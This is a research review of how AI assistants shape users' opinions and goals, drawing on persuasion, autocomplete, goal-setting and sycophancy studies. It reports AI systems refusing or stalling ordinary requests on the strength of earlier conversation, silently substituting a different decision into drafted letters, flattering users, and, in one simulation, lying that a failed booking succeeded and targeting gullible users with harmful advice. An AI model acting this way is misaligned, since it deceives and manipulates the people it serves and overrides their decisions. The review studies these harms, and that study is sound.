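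In Sabour's trial, and in the policy and investment parts of Google DeepMind's, AI systems given a covert goal influenced people even without instructions to use manipulative techniques. A company could add such a goal in a line of text that users never see. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI-mediated services. A company that earns a commission on training courses would have a reason to make its assistant present the teacher's options selectively, and the trials suggest that many users would find the assistant helpful.

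The objection that participants were paid for their attention is strongest against predictions of mass political persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. The estimate was $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is cheaper but not dramatically so. However, payment does not fully explain how participants behaved. In the trials on 707 issues, they could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven. Participants were also unlikely to be only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since some of the effect remained months later.

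Attention is much less of an obstacle for a personal assistant. The teacher starts the conversation herself, about a decision she cares about, and may return to it for months. She might also be harder to persuade than a paid participant, because she knows more about her own job than most people know about the policies in these trials. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

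## Trials of suggestions in writing and goal-setting

Participants in persuasion trials usually discuss a disputed question with a partner who takes a side. When the chemistry teacher asks an assistant to help her finish a letter or write down her goals for the month, she is focused on her own task, and any influence comes through the help she receives. Researchers have tested this kind of influence with programs that complete people's sentences, chatbots that turn wishes into plans, and an assistant that drafts letters on the user's instructions.

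### Essays with a biased autocomplete

Autocomplete predicts how a sentence will continue and offers the words to the writer, who can accept them or keep typing. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether biased completions would change writers' opinions. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the completions changed opinions on two topics and that most participants did not notice the bias. Naaman said that writing this way feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

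Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues built on this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could add to the essay by pressing the tab key. A second group wrote without help. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that included questions on unrelated subjects to disguise its purpose.

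People who wrote with the biased autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Models instructed to persuade people in conversation have typically moved them by 8 to 13 points, so the autocomplete had a roughly similar effect without arguing with anyone. The topics and scales differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

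In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 offered suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the model completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. People who saw the suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions toward the position the suggestions favored, while people who wrote alone did not.

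Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

As in the persuasion trials, the researchers chose which side the model took, so the results are not evidence that people drift toward a model's own tendencies. The experiments also measured only short-term changes in attitude, and nobody knows whether these last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

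### What the writing itself adds

The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. The preprint attributed part of the autocomplete's influence to people taking biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, makes only the weaker claim that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. The weaker claim fits the design better, because people with the list read all the arguments before they started writing, whereas people with autocomplete saw each one just as they were looking for something to write. Timing may therefore account for some of the difference.

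Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and named three candidates:

- In cognitive dissonance, people adjust the attitude they report so that it agrees with what they have just written.
- In self-perception, they infer their attitude from what they have written, much as a reader would.
- In biased scanning, the arguments they have written about are at the front of their minds when someone asks for their opinion.

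The first two are forms of self-persuasion and the third works through attention, so they could affect a person's goals differently. Suppose the teacher is writing an application for the management course, and autocomplete finishes "I want to leave teaching because" with "I am ready to lead a team". If she infers her wishes from her own sentence, she may come to see leadership as one of her aims. If the sentence only brings leadership to mind, thinking about her children that evening might be enough to undo the effect.

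About 30 per cent of those offered suggestions in the first experiment accepted none, yet their attitudes also shifted. This counts against the simplest account of self-persuasion, in which only the accepted words matter. But a writer can ignore a suggestion and make the same point in her own words, so her own writing may still have influenced her. This comparison is also weaker than the main one, because these people chose to accept nothing.

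Suggestions may also affect what people say about themselves. An early version of *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, recorded in the US National Science Foundation's repository, includes a related experiment in which 200 people introduced themselves to others. The researchers had trained the autocomplete to favor the topic of interests, work or hospitality. The results suggested that this could change which topics people wrote about. An assistant could steer attention this way without making any claim the user might dispute. The abstract does not report whether people's view of themselves also changed.

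### Warnings before and after

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This surprised the researchers. They had expected people to resist a bias once they knew about it, and they knew that similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The Transmitter cites a 1997 paper in which a warning beforehand also made no difference.

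This is a problem for the idea that influence becomes acceptable once it is open. Influence is no longer hidden from people who know that an assistant is biased, but in this experiment those people were influenced just as much.

A more specific warning might still work. People told only that a tool is biased must still work out which arguments are missing while they write. In the trials on conspiracy theories, a later correction reversed the effect of a model that had promoted them. Perhaps the teacher would benefit more from seeing the figure an assistant left out than from a general notice that it can be one-sided. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear alongside the biased suggestions.

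Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. A little evidence from outside AI supports this precaution. In a study of 104 Facebook users, also listed in the National Science Foundation's repository, people who did some reflective writing were less likely to accept suggested privacy and security settings.

### Chatbots that make goals more specific

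Goal-setting trials address more directly whether AI changes what people want, because participants start by naming something they want. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 British adults to set a goal of their own, such as running a marathon, getting a promotion or learning to program in Python. The researchers also asked them for a plan linking a situation to an action, such as going for a run after work on Tuesdays.

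The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five chatbots. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then accepted whatever the participant typed. A second guided participants through the process in scripted steps. The other three used GPT-4o to add suggestions, feedback or both to those steps. The suggestions were three examples tailored to the participant's goal. To give feedback, the chatbot pointed out what was missing, for instance by asking when the participant wanted to achieve the goal. In the version without suggestions, the feedback included no examples.

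| Chatbot | Specificity of goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act (average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance made goals more specific, and feedback made them even more specific. Adding suggestions to guidance had no detectable further effect. In its feedback, the chatbot asked for a time frame and a measurable outcome, and the specificity score gave points for both, so part of the gain from feedback came from people answering the chatbot's questions.

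In most cases, then, the participant presumably supplied the outcome, and the chatbot prompted her to add requirements such as a date and a number. The researchers had instructed it to do this, following a psychological theory of effective goals, so the requirements are poor evidence of GPT-4o's own tendencies. They could still affect what a person pursues. With this chatbot, the teacher might turn "free evenings" into "home by half past five, four days a week, from September". The new goal is easier to plan for, but it leaves out whether she still has any energy for her children when she gets home.

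People who used the chatbot with all three features reported a weaker intention to act than people who used the simplest version. Their commitment was also slightly lower, but that could have been due to chance. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have made people more aware of the effort involved, or that the more elaborate chatbot may have reduced their sense of autonomy. They cite earlier research in which AI-generated goals weakened people's motivation when the goals felt imposed. Learning how much training a marathon takes is useful even if it makes someone want to run one less, but it is a loss if she no longer feels that the goal is hers.

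The trial ended once people had set their goals, so it cannot show whether they acted on them. The main analyses did not compare the content of the finished goals with the chatbot's suggestions. A goal copied from one of the three examples could have received the same score as a goal unrelated to any of them.

### Career goals that turned into other goals

In a second, two-week trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to three groups. They analysed the 323 who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. They asked everyone to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals without help. Another first answered written questions about their work, their priorities and what gave them energy. The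 third discussed the same subjects with "Leon", a career coach running on Claude Sonnet, for an average of about 22 minutes.

| Outcome | No support | Written questions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Specificity of goals (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Fitness and health goals | 1.2% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
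| Personal finance goals | 2.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% |

The chatbot group reported more progress than the group without support, by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 63rd percentile. It did not report detectably more progress than the group given a written questionnaire. Leon's users felt more accountable for their goals at first, but after two weeks they no longer differed from the questionnaire group. Commitment was similar in all three groups. Participants rated their own progress, and people who feel accountable to a coach may report more of it.

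The change in content is more directly relevant to drift. The researchers asked for career goals, but 40 per cent of the chatbot group's goals were about something else. Reflection alone does not explain this, because people who answered written questions on much the same topics set almost entirely career goals.

Schimpf and colleagues think that the conversation uncovered priorities people already had. The researchers had instructed Leon to help with career goals but to follow the participant's own priorities and not to impose goals from outside. If so, someone who really wanted to get fit could tell Leon, whereas the other two groups followed the researchers' request more literally. Leon's users also wanted their goals for reasons of their own about as much as the other groups did. This is some evidence that the goals weren't forced on them, although Leon's influence may have made the goals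 feel like their own.

Alternatively, Claude Sonnet may tend to raise exercise and saving when people talk about their lives, and participants may have taken up the idea. Fitness goals were at least twelve times as common in the chatbot group as in either of the others, which is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with many people wanting to get fit and Leon giving them room to say it. The conversation transcripts could help separate these explanations by showing who mentioned exercise first, and so could separately measuring which goals the model favours. The researchers report neither check, so the trial shows that a conversation can change the kind of goal people set, but not whether people moved toward the model's own suggestions.

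The analyses of specificity and content were exploratory. A Claude model coded the goals without information about which group each came from, and Schimpf and colleagues recommend that people check its coding.

### When an earlier conversation overrides a new instruction

In the trials above, the person's own opinion or goal changes. An assistant that carries out tasks can also act on a goal that its user has dropped. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in. It occurs when the assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a particular user, the "relational schema", override her present instruction without her permission.

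Yang began with 118 public reports of assistants and companion apps. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant refused, listed the images the user had already tried that day, and called the requests procrastination. Yang contrasts this with a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for it anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Unlike the first user, he had authorised the refusal in advance. Such reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is, because people choose what to post.

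Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. Each model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove an employee named Alex. The executive then reversed the decision without explanation and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the text in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked for an explanation first, while GPT-5.5 supplied it in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could test supplied it in all 130 runs.

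Sometimes the models wrote a text but changed its content. In another scenario, a founder talked through a plan to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided the email as requested. In 45, the model did not provide an email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4, used here in place of GPT-5.5, never wrote the email as requested and substituted a different decision in 13 of 15 responses.

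Some of the withholding is arguably defensible, because a human adviser who had spent an hour helping someone reach one decision might also ask what had changed before drafting the opposite. Yang did not test how the models respond when the user gives a reason. A rewritten email is harder to defend, because the founder might send it without noticing the changes.

Yang tested what people do with such a letter in an experiment with 360 adults, using an imaginary investment scenario. Participants worked with an assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up. After bad news, they chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to draft a cancellation. Yang scripted the assistant's replies and varied only its response to this instruction.

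| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing | Finally preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing it | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
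| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

When the assistant substituted a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying so, three-quarters of participants sent it. They rated this assistant as no more likely to be questioning their decision or trying to change their minds than the one that had obeyed. Eleven of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, so the letter they sent did not do what they wanted.

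The other 34 said that they now preferred suspension. The letter does not explain all of these preferences, because 43 per cent of participants went back to suspension even when the assistant wrote exactly what they had asked for. Substitution raised that share by about 27 percentage points. Yang asked about preferences only after people had sent the letter, so some may have noticed the change and agreed with it, while others may have adjusted their preference to match what they had just done, as in the self-persuasion accounts of co-writing. The stakes were imaginary, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but could not edit it themselves.

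Lock-in mostly pulls a user back toward her own earlier position, much as a system that maximises initial reward would in the formal models. Drift toward the model's tendencies is a different effect, but the two can combine. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 resisted bringing Alex back more often than they resisted closing the job to him permanently, which suggests that the models' own leanings also played a part. The model may also have helped shape the user's earlier position. If an assistant suggested a management title in the teacher's first week and she accepted it, lock-in could keep that requirement in her plan after she has changed her mind, so her second thoughts would do less to correct the assistant's influence. Yang's tests used a single long conversation, and whether assistants with memory do this over months remains untested.

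Yang describes lock-in as the counterpart of sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user says now. A user who changes her mind could encounter either problem, depending on whether the assistant relies on her latest message or on what it inferred from her earlier ones.

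## Sycophancy: how training produces it and what it does to users

OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but in April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT that was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Research on the causes of sycophancy has focused on the human ratings that companies use in training.

### How ratings can reward agreement

In its standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps:

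1. People read two answers to the same message and pick the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. It gives any answer a score.
3. The company tunes the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose two answers to the chemistry teacher are equally clear and polite. One backs her plan to start a tutoring company, the other points out a flaw in it, and raters pick the first 56 times in 100. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the first answer scores higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Tuning normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If tuning works perfectly, it changes the odds that the assistant backs her plan as follows:

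new odds = old odds × exp(0.24/β)

An assistant that originally gave each answer half the time will back her 56 per cent of the time if β is 1, which matches the raters, and 92 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to a particular bias in the people who label the data, and proves when that bias makes the learned score favour agreement over correctness.

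The first detailed evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user said she liked it and less when she said she disliked it. When a user questioned an answer by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

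To test whether human ratings cause sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was among the most influential features, though none changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Ratings are therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy, but the study did not show that they are the only one.

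### What 2026 measurements add

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified, because agreement is not a fault when the user is right. They used a language model to identify such agreement, and its judgements matched human ones about 92 per cent of the time. They applied it to three collections of human ratings, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used (HH-RLHF in the table). The last two columns show how often the more agreeable answer won minus how often it lost, in percentage points.

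| Collection of ratings | More agreeable answer won | More agreeable answer lost | Win–loss gap, valid factual claims | Win–loss gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Raters preferred agreement only slightly overall, and in two of the three collections they preferred it mainly where the user deserved it. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, they also rewarded agreement with bad moral claims. Raters' preferences seem to depend a great deal on who they are and what role they have. These results weaken but don't refute the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. As Bhattacharjee and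 colleagues point out, a model could learn from many correct users that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with mistaken users too.

Companies also use language models as raters, with written instructions on what to reward. The Meta researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a rater favour agreement, including supportiveness and social harmony. They compared training a small Llama model on instructions that emphasised these values with training it on instructions that suppressed them. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Because the researchers chose values they expected to have this effect and used one small model, the experiment demonstrates a possible cause of sycophancy but doesn't measure how much it contributes to sycophancy in commercial assistants.

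Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, putting a user's profile directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The users were invented and each model answered a single message, so months of real memories could have a larger or smaller effect. Still, an assistant with a record of the teacher's frustrations may be less likely to object to her plans than one with no information about her.

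These figures are differences, and absolute rates depend heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of seven model families. In that comparison, a simple statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with a false belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

### Training on a thumbs-up

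Paid raters judge an assistant's answers to other people's messages, so the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will score it. When the user gives the score, her messages reveal what she is likely to reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what an assistant learns from user scores in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

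The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, as the assistant, and other language models played the users. In each round, the users talked with the assistant and gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated assistant.

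Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, because the simulated users rewarded support for what they wanted. It also came to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In another setting, users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows an influence incentive in a working language model, whereas earlier demonstrations used recommender systems.

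Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The others rated sound advice higher. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the details did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

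Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were poor at finding the problem, since an assistant trained with users of whom 2 per cent were gameable scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In one, users asked the assistant to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

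The experiment used simulated users, and its designers decided what those users would reward. It therefore cannot show how many real people would approve of harmful advice, though it suggests that a small minority may be enough for a model to learn to give it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. The Meta results on user profiles show that personal details can increase inappropriate agreement even without training on that user's feedback. Neither finding shows a commercial assistant singling out vulnerable people, but in 2025 OpenAI found that thumbs-up data from real users could contribute to sycophancy.

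### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

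The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the causes.

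OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. This was a real case of the selection among versions that Krueger and colleagues had simulated, although no one measured whether the chosen version changed what users wanted.

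OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with clearly "different goals than they want for it". OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release, even when users react well.

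### Conflicts with other people

The withdrawal shows that a company can produce sycophancy by accident. Later that year, experiments began to show whether sycophancy changes people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for 2,405 participants in all.

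The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer models may behave differently.

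In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a dispute from their own lives and discussed it over eight exchanges with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On scales from 1 to 7, those with the endorsing AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. When these participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsement.

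Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect. Participants who saw the adviser as objective were influenced more. Many described the sycophantic AI as fair or honest when it was only repeating their view.

An important limitation of these experiments is that the comparison AI disapproved of the user, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The evidence for the "dependence" in their title is limited to participants trusting the endorsing AI more and saying they were 13 per cent more likely to consult it again.

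### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

A longer experiment addresses both problems. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral version, a second pass of the model removed any affirming language from the replies. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, most involving a questionable plan such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

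People who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with others. They reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. They also felt better understood by the AI as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory between conversations.

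Several expected effects did not appear. The sycophantic AI left people more certain of their views than the challenging AI did, but no more certain than the neutral one did. It also did not lead them to rate themselves further above the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI. These results suggest that criticism from the comparison AI accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

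Many people would choose a sycophantic AI even after trying alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

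### Stronger views and overconfidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, an effect that Ibrahim and colleagues did not find. The studies covered different topics, and a chatbot that advises on personal habits may affect self-image less than one that confirms a person's politics.

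Participants enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. In the persuasion trials, too, facts accounted for most of the effect. An assistant that stopped complimenting its users but still selected evidence that favored their side might therefore strengthen their views almost as much, and they would have less reason to notice.

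This can happen even to people who aren't gullible. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false confidence with a sycophantic AI. An invented example shows how repeated agreement can do this. Suppose the teacher thinks her tutoring company has an even chance of success, and believes that the assistant backs nine in ten good plans and three in ten bad ones. If it backs hers, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. If she returns with two further versions of the plan and treats each answer as fresh evidence, three endorsements take her to 96 per cent. Her reasoning is sound, but if the assistant actually backs nine in ten plans of either kind, she has misjudged how readily it agrees. Its answers then contain no information, and her chance of success is still even.

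### People trust agreement but move more after disagreement

In all these trials, agreement strengthened what people already thought or left it unchanged. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) compared agreement with disagreement. In the study, 1,000 British adults talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a subject such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side to argue, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others.

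Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, warmer, more trustworthy and more persuasive. Yet their opinions changed more after they talked with a model that disagreed. Participants moved an average of about 0.2 points toward the model's side on a five-point scale, and most of that movement came from those who had started on the other side.

People who already agree have less room to move, though only 3 per cent of participants began at the end of the scale. Part of the difference could be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. That change looks like persuasion by a disagreeing model or resistance to an agreeing one. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so Eder and colleagues could not subtract this effect. The effect does not change their main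 point about perception, which is that people's sense of how persuasive a model was did not match how far it had moved them.

The finding matters for drift because sycophancy conflicts with the other ways a model can influence people. An assistant that always agrees with people loses most of its chances to persuade them of its own position. If it had strong views of its own, it could change their views more, but they would trust it less and might choose a more agreeable assistant.

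### When agreement counts as drift

An assistant can agree with people without causing drift, which requires movement toward the model's own tendencies. Suppose 500 teachers lean toward leaving the profession and 500 toward staying, and each asks an assistant for advice. It backs 90 per cent of each group, who keep to their plans, and challenges the rest, half of whom change their minds. Twenty-five people switch in each direction, so 500 still leave. Most of the teachers may be more confident than before, some of them wrongly, but the overall split has not changed. This is entrenchment, and calling it drift would hide the fact that people are becoming more committed to their initial aims.

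Now suppose the assistant backs 90 per cent of those who want to leave but only 60 per cent of those who want to stay. It challenges 200 of those who want to stay and 100 of them change their minds, so 575 teachers leave. The assistant has still agreed with most people, and few would suspect a bias, but it has moved the group toward leaving. An overall rate of sycophancy would not reveal this imbalance, but a researcher could detect it by giving a model the same situation with opposite wishes and comparing how often it agrees. Two of the models in Yang's tests showed a similar imbalance over whether to bring an employee back.

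A model might instead favour whichever aims win approval. If those aims differ from user to user, the result is entrenchment again. If approval regularly rewards the same kind of aim, people with different starting points move in a common direction, which is drift. The failed bookings in Williams's simulation are an example of drift. Users arrived wanting to travel, and the assistant pushed them toward staying at home because it could win approval for that but not for admitting that it had failed to book. This tendency came from which requests the assistant could satisfy, not from any opinion about travel in its training.

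In trials with real people, the evidence for a common direction is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in a dispute less often. If approval regularly favours self-focused advice, users with different disputes could all become less inclined to make peace. But the sycophantic AI had no effect on blame or perspective-taking when compared with a neutral AI, which counts against a strong version of this hypothesis.

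The clearest change shared across these trials was that people came to favor the AI as an adviser. This doesn't show whether they changed what they want from their lives, but it could affect whether other changes last. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI were slightly more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough, and expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. If the teacher therefore skips the conversation with her partner, one of the people most likely to ask what happened to her free evenings has less chance to do so.

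## Conversation records: who sets the goals in shared work

Researchers chose how the AI would behave in the trials, whereas in ordinary conversations people bring their own tasks and the assistant behaves as it usually does. Records of these conversations have no control group, but they can show who first stated each requirement and what came just before it.

### How CoTrace divides the credit

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, an automated method for extracting this information. It treats a goal as an outcome plus its requirements and analyses a conversation in four stages, using language models to make the judgements.

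1. A model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting, and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. It also lists the outcomes that the two parties are working toward, and separates main outcomes from sub-tasks.
2. For each outcome, a model lists the requirements and notes which actions created, revised or deleted them.
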